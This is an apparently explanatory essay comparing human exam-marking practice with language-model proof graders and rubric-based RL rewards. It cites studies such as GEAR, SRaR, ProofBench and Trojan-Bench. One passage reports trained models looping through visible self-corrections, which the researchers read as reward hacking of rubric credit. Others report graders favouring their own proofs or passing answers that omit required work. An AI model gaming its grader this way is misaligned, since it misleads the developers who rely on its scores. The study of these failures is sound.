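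Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, wrote the olympiad rule into their prompts. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to write marking schemes for 145 contest problems from the reference solutions, with parallel chains of checkpoints if a problem has more than one legitimate approach. The grader takes the largest subtotal, never adds points across chains, and counts shared steps only once. They separately instructed the grader to match the steps of any other valid method to checkpoints with the same logical role, and not to deduct points for a missing step that the method doesn't need.

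During the development of these prompts, experts complained that partial credit tended to follow the official solution. For the first problem of USEMO 2024, the generated scheme gave points for steps in the official solution, whereas Chen's scheme gave points for the strength of the bound the contestant proved. An item that names a step usually can't apply to many methods, but one that names a result can, much like a mark in Scotland's generic scheme.

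The flexible instruction helped a strong grader but not weaker ones. Ma and colleagues compared several models' scores for 435 proofs with scores from human experts, on a scale of 0 to 7. OpenAI's o3 had an average error of 0.96 points under the flexible instruction and 1.10 under a strict one, which required it to penalize any departure from the scheme. Under the strict instruction, o3 scored proofs 0.3 points too low on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller o4-mini scored proofs too high under both instructions but were more accurate under the strict one, where Gemini's error fell from 1.34 to 1.23.

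When Ma and colleagues gave six grader models a reference solution as well as the marking scheme, all six gave higher scores on average. o3 had been scoring 0.38 points too low, so this made it more accurate, and its average error fell from 1.07 to 0.96. The other five became less accurate. Gemini's scores, for example, went from 0.15 points too high to 0.63. The reference solution may still have made graders harsher on proofs that used an unusual method, since there were few of these and the averages cover all the proofs.

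o3's error also depended on the marking scheme. It rose from 0.96 to 1.16 when Gemini wrote new schemes with the same prompt, partly because the human experts had used the original schemes. There is more than one reasonable way to divide the marks for the same official solution.

### Correct work after a mistake

The 2026 Scottish paper has a simple example of follow-through marks, in which candidates have to write 2x² + 20x + 3 in the form p(x + q)² + r for three marks. The answer is 2(x + 5)² − 47. One sample candidate takes out the factor 2 but forgets to halve the 20:

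1. 2(x² + 20x) + 3, which loses the first mark.
2. 2((x + 10)² − 100) + 3, which earns the second mark as follow-through.
3. 2(x + 10)² − 197, which earns the third.

Another candidate makes the same mistake but leaves out the first line. This candidate gets one mark instead of two, although the final answers are identical, because the marker can give follow-through marks only after seeing where the error happened.

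Markers can give marks for work that follows from an error, even when the error produces an impossible value. In a question about angles p and q in two right-angled triangles, one candidate misuses Pythagoras' theorem and gets √194, or about 13.9, for a side of a triangle whose hypotenuse is 13. This makes the sine of q about 1.07, although a sine can't be more than 1. The candidate loses the mark for the sine of q but can still get follow-through marks for the sine, cosine and tangent of p + q. The instructions include an explicit rule against penalizing such impossible values.

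Qualifications Scotland allows marks after an error only if the remaining work is about as difficult as it would have been without the error. In an integration question, for instance, one mark is available only for integrating a term with a negative power, so a candidate whose mistake removes the negative power can't get it. If a question asks candidates to show a given result, they normally can't get the last mark as follow-through. They already know the last line, so writing it after a mistake is poor evidence that they derived it.

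AQA's follow-through marks can't normally bring a student up to full marks within one part of a question. In a three-mark example, students write down a matrix and multiply it by another. A student who starts with the wrong matrix but multiplies it correctly gets two marks, the same as a student who starts with the right one but makes a slip in the multiplication.

Olympiad graders are much less forgiving, because each step of a proof supports the conclusion only if the steps it relies on are true. If an early claim is false and there is no easy repair, the rest may prove nothing, however well the contestant reasons from it. Graders deduct much less for an error that is easy to repair. In one USEMO algebra problem, contestants lost 1 point for assuming that certain coefficients had to be whole numbers when they could be fractions, as long as the proof was easy to patch.

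Some proofs fall between these cases because they depend on a true claim the contestant hasn't proved. The marking scheme for the USEMO geometry problem with three circles gives points for such conditional proofs if the assumption is reasonable. On Problem 3 at IMO 2025, some contestants assumed that a function equals 1 at some number greater than 1, and proved from this that it equals 1 at all large primes. vEnhance wishes the scheme had listed how many points this was worth. A conditional proof like this can become part of a complete proof once someone proves the assumption. A calculation with a sine of 1.07 can't lead to the right answer, but it can still show that the candidate knows the formula for sin(p + q), which is what the school examiner wants to know.

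### Credit that depends on earlier criteria

Rubric rewards can have the opposite problem of giving credit for later work when the earlier work it depends on is wrong or missing. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* uses the term in its title for cases where a criterion adds or subtracts reward even though the condition that makes it relevant is not met. For example, an answer may get credit for using evidence well when the evidence is wrong, or lose credit for omitting a medical disclaimer when it gave no medical advice. This can happen even when the judge assesses each criterion correctly on its own, because the error comes from adding up the scores.

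School examiners would use a dependent mark here. The same rule in training, known as hard gating, cancels a later criterion completely if the earlier one fails. The researchers' own method, GEAR, reduces the later credit instead. When a criterion depends on one earlier criterion, the rule is:

adjusted score = later score × (earlier score + (1 − earlier score) × λ)

The scores are the judge's estimates, from 0 to 1, that each criterion holds. The number λ is the share of credit that remains if the earlier criterion fails. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the earlier criterion determines whether the later one applies at all. Suppose the judge gives the later criterion 0.9 but the earlier one only 0.1. The credit for the later criterion is then:

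| Rule | Credit |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.90 |
| GEAR, weak dependency | 0.58 |
| GEAR, strong dependency | 0.25 |
| GEAR, later criterion may not apply | 0.09 |
| Hard gating | 0 |

GEAR's dependencies range from a strict dependent mark (λ = 0) to a full follow-through mark (λ = 1), both familiar exam rules.

The researchers trained two small models with GRPO, changing only the rule for combining criteria. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on medical, writing and legal tests was 66.4 with a plain sum, 64.0 with hard gating and 72.6 with GEAR. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9 respectively. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer to the plain sum's in 73% of the cases where they had a preference.

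The strict rule did worse than ignoring dependencies altogether, probably because judges make mistakes, and under hard gating one wrong verdict on an early criterion can remove the credit for several later ones. In 300 human-labelled cases, hard gating kept only 23% of the later credit that should have counted, compared with 65% for GEAR. A strict dependent mark makes more sense when the marker can reliably tell whether the student earned the earlier mark.

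The researchers achieved about half of GEAR's gain with a simpler remedy. They wrote each condition into the later criterion itself and then used a plain sum. This gave an average of 70.2 across both models, compared with 66.5 for the original rubrics and 73.3 for GEAR. Developers can use this remedy without changing the program that calculates the reward.

GEAR can't represent alternatives, such as a rubric that accepts either of two methods. If an early criterion describes a step that only the reference method needs, an answer that uses another method loses the credit for that step and part of the credit for every criterion that depends on it. Olympiad graders avoid this by keeping a separate list of criteria for each approach.

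GEAR also relies on reasonable verdicts for individual criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a judge passes an answer that leaves out what the criterion requires. An answer that omits a required action can then score at least as high as one that includes it, and GRPO may reinforce the omission.

### Rewards for separate steps

GRPO normally applies one advantage to every word of a solution, so even a correct overall score can give the wrong signal for parts of it. In 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, Xie and colleagues found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with the right answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with the wrong answer. A right-or-wrong reward would reinforce those wrong steps and discourage those correct ones. The judge assessed each step assuming the previous ones were correct, much as an examiner does for follow-through, so some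 of the correct steps in failed solutions may have continued from an error.

Their method, SRaR, gives steps their own rewards. The policy has to number its steps, and a judge decides which rubric items each attempt satisfies and which step each item belongs to. The items that recommend a step share up to 0.8 points, known mistakes share a penalty of up to 1 point, and bonus items share up to 1 point. The program adds up the points for each step, compares them with the points for the same step number in other attempts, and converts them into an advantage for that step:

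advantage for a step = advantage from the final answer + advantage from the step's rubric points

Suppose two of eight attempts reach the right answer. The final-answer advantage is then about 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six. If half of the attempts earn 0.4 points for step 2 and the rest earn nothing, the step's advantage is 1 for those that earn the points and −1 for the rest. A good second step in an attempt with a wrong final answer gets −0.58 + 1 = 0.42, so the update still reinforces it. A poor second step in such an attempt gets −1.58.

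This resembles step marks in a school exam, but without follow-through. In the problem about x and y, the last recommended step is to subtract 2 from both sides of xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12 to get xy + 1/(xy) = 10. If an attempt multiplied 3 by 4 incorrectly and got 15, subtracting 2 correctly would give 13, which doesn't meet the criterion as written. To allow follow-through, the rubric would have to describe the operation instead of the number, and the judge would have to check the result against the attempt's own earlier line.

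On six mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% with SRaR, 69.0% when the rubric produced one score for the whole answer, and 67.3% with a right-or-wrong reward. For the 32-billion-parameter model, SRaR's gain over the single rubric score was 2.8 points. Both rubric methods used the same rubrics and judge. In one attempt at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American contest with numerical answers, SRaR's model got 14 right, and every step in those solutions was correct. The model trained on a single rubric score produced 10 such solutions out of 29, after one was excluded because its reasoning wasn't in a readable format.

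SRaR works best when attempts divide the work in similar ways. Step 2 of an unusual method may have little in common with step 2 of the reference method, but the program still compares their points. In roughly one case in five, the judge also disagreed with human annotators about which step an item belonged to.

### More than one attempt

Students who are unsure sometimes write two solutions and leave the examiner to choose. If Scottish candidates use the same strategy more than once and don't say which answer is final, markers score every attempt and take the lowest mark. If candidates try different valid strategies, markers apply this rule within each strategy and then award the highest result. Suppose the attempts with one strategy are worth 3 and 4 marks, and those with another are worth 1 and 5. The lowest marks are 3 and 1, so the candidate gets 3.

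Candidates can avoid this by crossing out an attempt. Scottish markers ignore crossed-out work if the candidate has replaced it, but mark it if there is no replacement and they can read it.

AQA relies more on the answer line. If a student uses two conflicting methods, the examiner marks the one that leads to the answer on that line. If the line is blank, the examiner marks both and awards the lower score. In a three-mark example, students have to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 7.2 and 9.6. They should add the squares to get 144 and take the square root, which is 12. Three students also try subtracting the squares, which is wrong:

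- The first gets 12 by the correct method but puts 6.34, the result of subtracting, on the answer line. This earns one mark, for squaring a side.
- The second leaves the answer line blank. The wrong method is worth one mark and the unfinished correct one is worth two, so the student gets one.
- The third puts 12 on the answer line and gets all three marks.

AQA's guidance for a particular question sometimes overrides this rule by allowing up to two method marks for correct work anywhere among several attempts.

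These rules matter most when a student can easily list possible answers. Suppose a student has narrowed a question down to five answers that seem equally likely, and writes all five. The student would be certain to get the mark if examiners accepted any correct answer, would have a 20% chance if they made the student choose one, and would never get it if they counted only the lowest-scoring answer. Full proofs raise less concern because a contestant can't easily write five in the hope that one is valid. Ma and colleagues tell their scheme writer to grade only the best of several distinct proofs, with a deduction if the proofs contradict each other.

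A policy would have a similar incentive to list answers if its checker accepted any match. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often trained models do this, and the closest evidence concerns models that keep revising their work. Xie and colleagues examined 960 attempts by each model at AIME 2025. They counted an attempt as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted its step numbering, repeated step headings or duplicated more than 10% of its paragraphs.

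| Model | Attempts that looped | Self-correction phrases per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| Trained on a single rubric score | 48.1% | 25.4 |
| Trained with SRaR | 26.5% | 14.8 |

Xie and colleagues regard the looping as reward hacking, because a rubric can give credit for visible checking and revision. The phrase counts fit this explanation, but the looping rates fit it less well because the untrained model looped even more often. Training on a single rubric score seems to have changed the kind of repetition rather than caused it. In one failed geometry attempt, the trained model used 34 revision phrases over nearly 31,000 characters and ran out of space before giving an answer.

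AQA's answer line would deal with both kinds of behaviour. Xie and colleagues already use a similar rule, requiring the policy to put its final answer in a marked box and basing the correctness reward on that answer. Answers graded by rubric often have no such box. In the sodium bicarbonate question, an answer that suggested both 150 and 780 milliequivalents could pass a criterion that asks for about 150. A judge that scored each conflicting recommendation and kept the lower score would fail it, which is safer when a patient might receive either dose.

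For proofs, taking the lowest score can be too harsh. Ma and colleagues found that their best grader sometimes gave almost no points to a correct proof because the model had first tried something else. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote down some wrong equations, started again and solved the problem. Human graders mark the final argument, but the automatic grader also counted the errors in the abandoned one. It would be better to instruct the grader to follow the Scottish rule for replaced work. A model can't cross out text it has already generated, so it would have to state clearly which attempt it was abandoning.

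## How human markers are kept consistent

Rules about abandoned attempts and carried-forward errors are fair only if every marker applies them the same way. An olympiad has few enough scripts for several mathematicians to read and argue about each one. England's exam boards mark millions of scripts in about three months, usually with one marker per answer, so they mostly check the markers instead.

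### Coordination at the IMO

At the IMO, the host country's coordinators and the leaders of each national team have to agree on every score. The IMO's *General Regulations* set out the procedure, which has four main steps:

1. The coordinators draft a marking scheme for each problem. The Jury, which consists of all the team leaders and a chair, approves it before the exam.
2. After the exam, the coordinators mark the scripts. Each team's leader and deputy leader mark their own team's scripts independently.
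3. Two coordinators meet the leader and deputy, compare scores and sign the ones they agree on.
4. If they can't agree on a score, they take it to the problem captain, who is in charge of that problem, and then to the chief coordinator. If there is still no agreement, the chief coordinator recommends a score to the Jury, which decides.

There isn't much time for the second step. Scripts for the second day's problems arrive in the afternoon, and the meetings start the next morning. In 2024, vEnhance read scripts from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m. Contestants write in their own languages, and the leaders translate where necessary. Drawings often made translation unnecessary for the scripts about Turbo the snail. Scripts for Problem 3 in 2025 were harder to follow, because it mattered whether a contestant had claimed something for one prime, all odd primes or only sufficiently large ones.

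Coordinators jokingly describe the meetings as an organised fight between leaders as defence lawyers and coordinators as prosecutors, but vEnhance finds them much friendlier. Each leader makes the best honest case for their contestants, while the coordinators try to treat all countries alike. This protects contestants well when a marker overlooks something valuable. It is probably less effective at catching mistakes that a marker overlooks, since leaders have little reason to look for them.

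The problem captain helps keep the standard even. The 2025 scheme for Problem 3 was harsh, and vEnhance had to call the captain over several times to assure leaders that it was that strict. To avoid a conflict of interest, the regulations require the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem to take over the coordinators' role for the host country's contestants, with the captain's help.

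A scheme written before the scripts arrive can't cover every mistake. On Problem 3 in 2025, contestants had to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) ≤ cn holds for every function f of a certain kind. Some gave too low a value because of a fixable slip in a calculation. Others supported their answer with an example function that worked except for one wrong value, f(2) = 8. The scheme had no rule for either mistake, so two pairs of coordinators could easily deduct different amounts.

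Waiting for the scripts would make the marking scheme more complete, but the leaders would vote on it after seeing their own contestants' answers.

### Appeals

None of the 2024 disputes had to go to the Jury. At the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO), a smaller committee hears any dispute that the chief coordinator can't settle. The *Guidelines for the Appeal Committee* set its membership at seven team leaders with varied language backgrounds. It can begin with five members, including the chair or deputy chair. A member involved in bringing an appeal steps down and acts as that contestant's leader, and the chair breaks ties.

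The leader and the coordinators each explain their view and propose a mark, and the leader translates the relevant parts of the solution into English. The committee must then apply the approved marking scheme. Changing the scheme requires special circumstances and the consent of both the chair of the Jury and the chief coordinator. Without this rule, a committee that sympathised with one contestant could give her a point that the coordinators had refused others for the same work.

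### Standardisation and seed items

According to Ofqual, England's exam regulator, more than 1.3 million students produced over 17 million scripts in summer 2025. Exam boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them, which is roughly 230 scripts per contract.

For GCSEs and A levels, which students usually take at 16 and 18, exam boards typically split scripts into separate questions, and each examiner marks many students' answers to the same question (Ofqual, *How GCSE and A level grading works*, 2025). According to Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory*, this helps reduce the halo effect, in which a student's earlier answers influence how a marker sees the later ones.

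Before marking real papers, examiners practise applying the mark scheme to sample answers, a process called standardisation. Tes, an education magazine, reports that they can start real marking only once their marks match those of the principal examiner, who sets the standard for the paper. Matching marks may not be enough, because an examiner can give the right mark for the wrong reason and then misjudge the next answer. *Online standardisation*, a study for Ofqual, found that fewer than half of examiners could see clear explanations of how the sample marks had been awarded.

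*Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, describes how boards then monitor the marking with seed items, which are answers that senior examiners have already marked. Seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's pile, and the examiner doesn't know which answers they are. The software compares the examiner's mark with the senior examiners' mark, known as the definitive mark. If the difference is within a set tolerance, the examiner carries on. Otherwise, the board may give guidance or retraining, or stop the examiner from marking.

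At WJEC, an exam board based in Wales, an examiner who has been stopped from live marking discusses the problem with a senior colleague and must mark further items before resuming. The board also reviews each examiner's work and decides whether to keep the marks, adjust them, or have a senior examiner mark the scripts again. Adjusting makes sense when an examiner is consistently too harsh or too lenient, but it can't correct erratic marking.

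Seeds are better at detecting habits than single mistakes. Suppose an examiner marks 1,000 answers, including 50 seeds, and the differences between the examiner's marks on the seeds and the definitive marks have a standard deviation of 1 mark. The average of the 50 differences has a standard error of 1 ÷ √50, or about 0.14 marks, so the seeds can show that an examiner is half a mark too harsh on average. After only 10 seeds, the standard error is about 0.32, and an average difference of half a mark could be due to chance. But the seeds won't reveal a misreading of one of the 950 ordinary answers.

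For long answers, some boards also have two examiners mark a random sample without seeing each other's marks. The board can then give the student the higher mark if the two are close enough, or it can have a senior examiner mark second and use that examiner's mark.

Rhead and colleagues point out that a board could easily make its marking look more consistent by using only seeds that are simple to mark. Examiners may also remember a seed they have seen before. If most examiners give a seed the same mark but the definitive mark is different, the definitive mark may be wrong.

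### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of consistency is exact agreement, the percentage of answers to which two markers give the same mark. A looser measure also counts marks that differ by one. For questions worth six marks, Rhead and colleagues found international studies with exact agreement of 46% to 75%, and agreement within one mark of 87% to 98%. Marking in England across seven subjects was broadly within these ranges or better from 2013 to 2017, and changed little over that time.

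Neither percentage distinguishes a disagreement of two marks from one of six, or allows for agreement by chance. Quadratic weighted kappa does both, and researchers often use it to compare model graders with human ones. It is:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks for the same script) ÷ (average squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

Quadratic weighted kappa measures how closely two markers agree. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree no better than they would if their marks were paired at random, and negative if they agree worse than that. It squares the difference between the two marks, so a difference of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

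Suppose two markers give these marks to ten olympiad scripts:

- First marker: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 6, 7, 7
- Second marker: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 7, 7, 7

The two markers differ by one mark on three of the ten scripts, so the average squared difference is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. Pairing each of the first marker's marks with each of the second's gives 100 pairs, with an average squared difference of 15.86. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.3 ÷ 15.86, or about 0.98.

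The table compares this with two other cases. In one, the second marker gives the same marks as the first, except for a 2 where the first gave a 6. In the other, the markers again differ by one mark on three scripts out of ten, but the scripts are essays of similar quality. The first marker gives them 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the second gives 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 5 and 5.

| Case | Exact agreement | Within one mark | Kappa |
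|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad scripts, three small differences | 70% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Olympiad scripts, one large difference | 90% | 90% | 0.89 |
| Similar essays, three small differences | 70% | 100% | 0.73 |

One disagreement about whether a contestant has solved the problem lowers kappa more than three small disagreements do. Kappa also depends on how much the scripts differ. The essay markers disagree by exactly as much as the first pair of olympiad markers, but their kappa is much lower because the essays are so alike. The gap in the olympiad scale tends to make kappa high, so a high kappa for olympiad marks doesn't show that markers can tell a 1 from a 2.

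Rhead and colleagues separate harshness from inconsistency by reporting the average difference from the definitive mark, which measures harshness, and the standard deviation of the differences, which measures inconsistency. An examiner who always gives one mark too few is unfair to their students, because other students have other examiners. Under GRPO, a verifier that always gave one mark too few would do no harm as long as no mark hit the bottom of the scale, because subtracting the group's average removes the error. If it scored only half the answers in a group too low, it would change which answers training reinforces.

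### From marks to grades

Students receive grades rather than marks, so Rhead and colleagues also estimated how often differences in marking would change a grade. They used 16.4 million comparisons from summer 2017, about 16.2 million of them from seeds. For each question, they calculated the average and variance of the differences from the definitive marks, then added these up over all the questions in a qualification.

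For example, an exam might have 20 questions worth four marks each, with marking differences that have a standard deviation of 0.5 marks per question. If the differences are independent, their variances add up to 20 × 0.25 = 5, so the standard deviation of the total is √5, or about 2.2 marks out of 80. That is less than 3% of the maximum, compared with 12.5% for a single question, because random differences partly cancel out. Independence is more plausible when different people mark the questions. A single examiner who was half a mark too harsh on every question would take 10 marks off the total.

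If each grade covers 10 marks, a student in the middle of a grade has about a 97% chance of receiving the definitive grade, which is the one the definitive marks would give. A student right on a boundary has only about an even chance. The researchers averaged these probabilities over the marks that students actually received. The result depends on the distance between boundaries as well as on the markers.

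The typical probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in mathematics to 0.52 in a combined English language and literature qualification. For history, English language and English literature, Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019) gives averages of about 0.55 to 0.6. The probability of being within one grade of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every subject.

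### The dispute over "wrong" grades

These figures started a long argument. In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, Sherwood weighted the subjects by their number of students and put the average probability at about 75%. He concluded that one grade in four is wrong, including about 200,000 of the previous summer's 811,776 A-level grades. He describes the data as exams marked by two people, but nearly all of it came from seeds, and the grade probabilities are model estimates.

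Sherwood argues that a careful examiner could reasonably have given a 54-mark script 53 or 55. If the grade boundary is at 55, the script's grade depends on who marked it.

Ofqual accepts that marks vary in this way but rejects the word "wrong". Its *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019) states that many answers have no single right mark, so more than one grade can legitimately reflect a student's performance. In *Dear Ofqual…*, Sherwood (2019) asked why the certificate then shows only one grade.

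Curnock Cook, a former director at England's Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, sides with Ofqual in *How reliable are exam grades?*, noting that exam boards changed only 9,910 of 846,885 AS and A-level grades in one year, just over 1%. This is weak evidence that the other 99% would stay the same if the papers were marked afresh. When a school asks for a review, the board may correct an error but shouldn't replace one legitimate mark with another. Reviewers can also see the original mark, and Morin, Black and colleagues, in *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, found that they tended to stay close to it.

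It is misleading to call a grade "wrong" when it rests on a defensible mark, and the definitive mark is itself only a senior examiner's judgement. But Sherwood is right that two legitimate grades can have very different consequences for a student. One remedy would be to print a score with a margin, such as 173 ± 4, instead of a grade. Ofqual considered something similar before it reformed GCSEs, but 84% of respondents to its consultation wanted to keep grades. Universities and employers would probably still set a cutoff somewhere on the new scale.

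### Why markers disagree

Morin and colleagues tested an earlier proposal that marking disagreements have four causes. They recruited experienced examiners from three biology and four English language exam papers. For each paper, the examiners marked 50 clean scripts and reviewed 50 that already had marks and comments. The examiners then met to discuss 120 answers whose marks had varied, and the researchers classified the reasons, allowing more than one per answer.

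| Cause | Example | Biology (64 answers) | English (56 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | Using the mark range for a different question | 21 | 15 |
| Lapse of attention | Giving a mark for "vasoconstricts" when the student wrote that the blood does this, not the blood vessels | 23 | 2 |
| Too little evidence in the answer | A handwritten letter that could be F or f, which stand for different versions of a gene | 51 | 35 |
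| Imprecise scheme | No rule for an answer that lists two correct features of fungal cells and two wrong ones | 15 | 48 |

The study also gives the last English figure as 46. All the scripts came from schools that had asked for a review, and the researchers picked the difficult answers, so these numbers don't measure how common each cause is in ordinary marking.

Standardisation and seeds work well against procedural errors, because an examiner who misunderstands the procedure will probably make the same mistake again. A lapse of attention may happen only once, so the best protection is a second person reading the same answer independently. At EGMO 2020, four people checked each of more than 1,200 solutions.

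When an answer contains too little evidence, more checking doesn't help much. An IMO leader can translate a sentence or decipher a symbol, but can't add a step that the contestant left out. Morin and colleagues suggest encouraging students to write short, properly punctuated sentences. They describe a biology answer in which it was unclear whether glycogen, glucose or insulin "travels to the liver", partly because the student had written one long sentence.

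An imprecise marking scheme needs either clearer rules, particularly for answers that mix right and wrong statements, or one person to decide unexpected cases, as an olympiad's problem captain does. Seeds can teach examiners to copy the definitive marks, but they don't make the scheme clearer. In the English meetings, the principal examiner had the final say, and senior examiners were often reluctant to admit giving a very different mark. Examiners may therefore agree closely with the definitive marks because they have all learned one person's preferences.

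### Consistent marking and worthwhile questions

Exam boards could avoid most marking disagreements by asking only multiple-choice questions. Ofqual accepts that these can test analysis and problem solving as well as memory, but doubts that they can test the ability to construct an argument. Rhead and colleagues therefore advise against setting one minimum level of consistency for all subjects. A minimum that history markers could meet would be too easy for mathematics, and one strict enough for mathematics would put pressure on history examiners to drop essays.

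Making a scheme more specific by listing the expected words can also lead examiners to scan for those words instead of reading the answer. This is how the mark for "vasoconstricts" came about, and it accounts for most of the lapses of attention in biology. In English, where examiners had to judge the whole piece, lapses were rare but disagreements about quality were common.

Examiners can also work without a mark scheme. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* summarises a study in which examiners either compared students' work two pieces at a time or put several pieces in order. Both methods ranked the work very similarly to ordinary marking. However, a ranking doesn't show a student which parts of an answer earned credit.

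Olympiad problems avoid much of this conflict because a proof's validity is not a matter of taste, even though contestants can answer in many ways. Markers still need a lot of expertise and time to check an unfamiliar proof, and EGMO 2020 used 40 coordinators for its 1,200 solutions. Curnock Cook writes that marking every school exam answer twice is currently unaffordable, and suggests that AI could do the second marking at a fraction of the cost. Ofqual (2026) does not prohibit this, since it rules out AI only as the sole means of deciding a student's mark.

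## Language models as markers

An exam board that wanted to use a language model as a second marker could first test it on scripts that senior examiners had already marked. Researchers have done this with olympiad proofs, and their results show roughly how far to trust a model to mark similar proofs. Marking is harder for a verifier used during training, because the policy it marks keeps changing in response to its marks.

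### How close models come to expert marks

Ma and colleagues compared marking instructions on ProofBench, a benchmark of 435 proofs. Three models wrote the proofs, for problems from the IMO, the Putnam and four other contests held between 2022 and 2025. Five people with Putnam or national olympiad experience marked the proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs marked by more than one person, the marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

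Six models then marked the same proofs, either with no other materials or with a marking scheme and a reference solution. The last two columns of the table give each model's average mark minus the experts', so a positive number means the model was too generous.

| Marker | Average error, no materials | Average error, with materials | Generosity, no materials | Generosity, with materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
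| o3 | 1.68 | 0.96 | +0.92 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.06 | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.34 | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.37 | +1.57 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 1.36 | +2.58 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.20 | +2.61 | +1.82 |

Without a marking scheme or a reference solution, all six models were too generous. o3 gave most of its extra marks to weak proofs, scoring those that deserved 0 to 2 about 1.7 points too high. It gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did with the materials. Both shifts narrow the gap that olympiad marking leaves between failures and solutions. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that without these materials, a model can't tell how much progress a proof has made.

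Their best marker, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both materials and takes the median mark. Its average error is 0.93, compared with 0.98 for a typical single run. Its marks are too low about as often as they are too high. When a mark was too high, ProofGrader had often given credit for following the layout of the marking scheme or using sophisticated machinery, even though the proof's central claims were false.

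Models can also favour their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many, but it marked o3's proofs almost exactly right on average. o3 did not favour its own proofs.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, found the same generosity towards weak proofs when they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a single prompt and no reference solution. Gemini marked model-written solutions to the 2025 IMO and USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) that human judges had already marked. Its average error was 2.32 points, worse than the 1.87 from giving every proof the average mark. It could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave less than 3.

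Their remedy is to make the model prepare as an olympiad grader would. It groups reference solutions from an online forum, finds the group most like the proof, breaks that group's solution into its main ideas, divides 7 points among them, and then marks the proof. In the version that gives points for milestones, the average error fell to 1.26, and kappa, the agreement measure that human markers also use, rose from 0.36 to 0.73. A reference solution without the point scheme raised kappa only to 0.42, so most of the gain came from setting the point scheme beforehand.

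### Four score levels

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the marks instead. It introduces IMO-Bench, a set of benchmarks that Google DeepMind used to prepare a model for the 2025 IMO. The guidelines for proofs list four levels: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results, and 0 for nothing of value. These levels skip 2 to 5, which fits the gap in the olympiad scale, though the human experts could still give any whole mark.

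Their automatic grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference solution and guidelines for each problem. It marked 840 proofs by 14 models, and the models' average marks had a correlation with those from human experts of 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half. The grader is evidently good enough to rank models. But these correlations don't show that it marks single proofs accurately. They wouldn't change if it gave every model an extra point, and random mistakes on single proofs largely cancel out in an average over 30 problems, as they do in an exam total.

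A separate test of 1,000 single proofs gave much worse results. The models saw only the problem and the proof, and had to choose one of the four levels, which were about equally common. The most accurate model, o3, chose the right level 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The smallest average error was 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points. Even a perfect marker would have had an average error of 3.9%, because some of the experts' marks lay between the levels.

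When the grader had the reference solution and guidelines, it most often confused scores of 0 and 1. This mistake does the least harm in a contest but is one of the most harmful in GRPO training, because a single 1 in a group of zeros gets the same advantage as a full solution would in its place.

### Proofs with planted errors

ProofBench and IMO-Bench both use mistakes that the models happened to make. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead planted errors in copies of correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. They picked a target mark for each copy at random, then added errors, such as a logical gap or a theorem that doesn't apply, to bring it down to that mark under the marking scheme. Two experts marked each of the 48 solutions in the resulting benchmark, Trojan-Bench.

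The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within a point of each other on 85%, for a kappa of 0.76. Models given the marking scheme and reference solution all had kappas below 0.70, even when each model marked every solution 16 times and the researchers took the most common mark. Without those materials, the best model's kappa was 0.53.

The materials raised kappa by only 0.06 on average, and a few small models did better without them. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B often failed to follow the reference solution and made up claims about it.

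The materials also had the opposite effect on the models' generosity from the one in ProofBench. With the materials, 18 of the 20 model versions tested gave too many marks. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the DeepSeek models gave too few. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning mode switched off marked 2.1 points too high with the materials and 2.5 points too low without them.

The way Ospanov and colleagues made the proofs probably explains this. A damaged copy of the reference solution looks much like the original, so a marker given both can easily tick off items that no longer hold. Under the researchers' marking rules, a proof with an error in a fundamental step also lost points on later steps that depend on it. A model that marks each item separately would in effect give follow-through marks, which olympiad graders rarely do. Without the reference, a model may treat a proof with a definite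 mistake as entirely worthless.

Models are generous markers in some conditions but not all. They are usually generous in the conditions closest to rubric training, where the verifier has to decide whether an imperfect answer meets a list of criteria. Nvidia's model judges made the same kind of mistake on the two problems its system failed to solve at the 2026 IMO.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

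### Arguing for every mark

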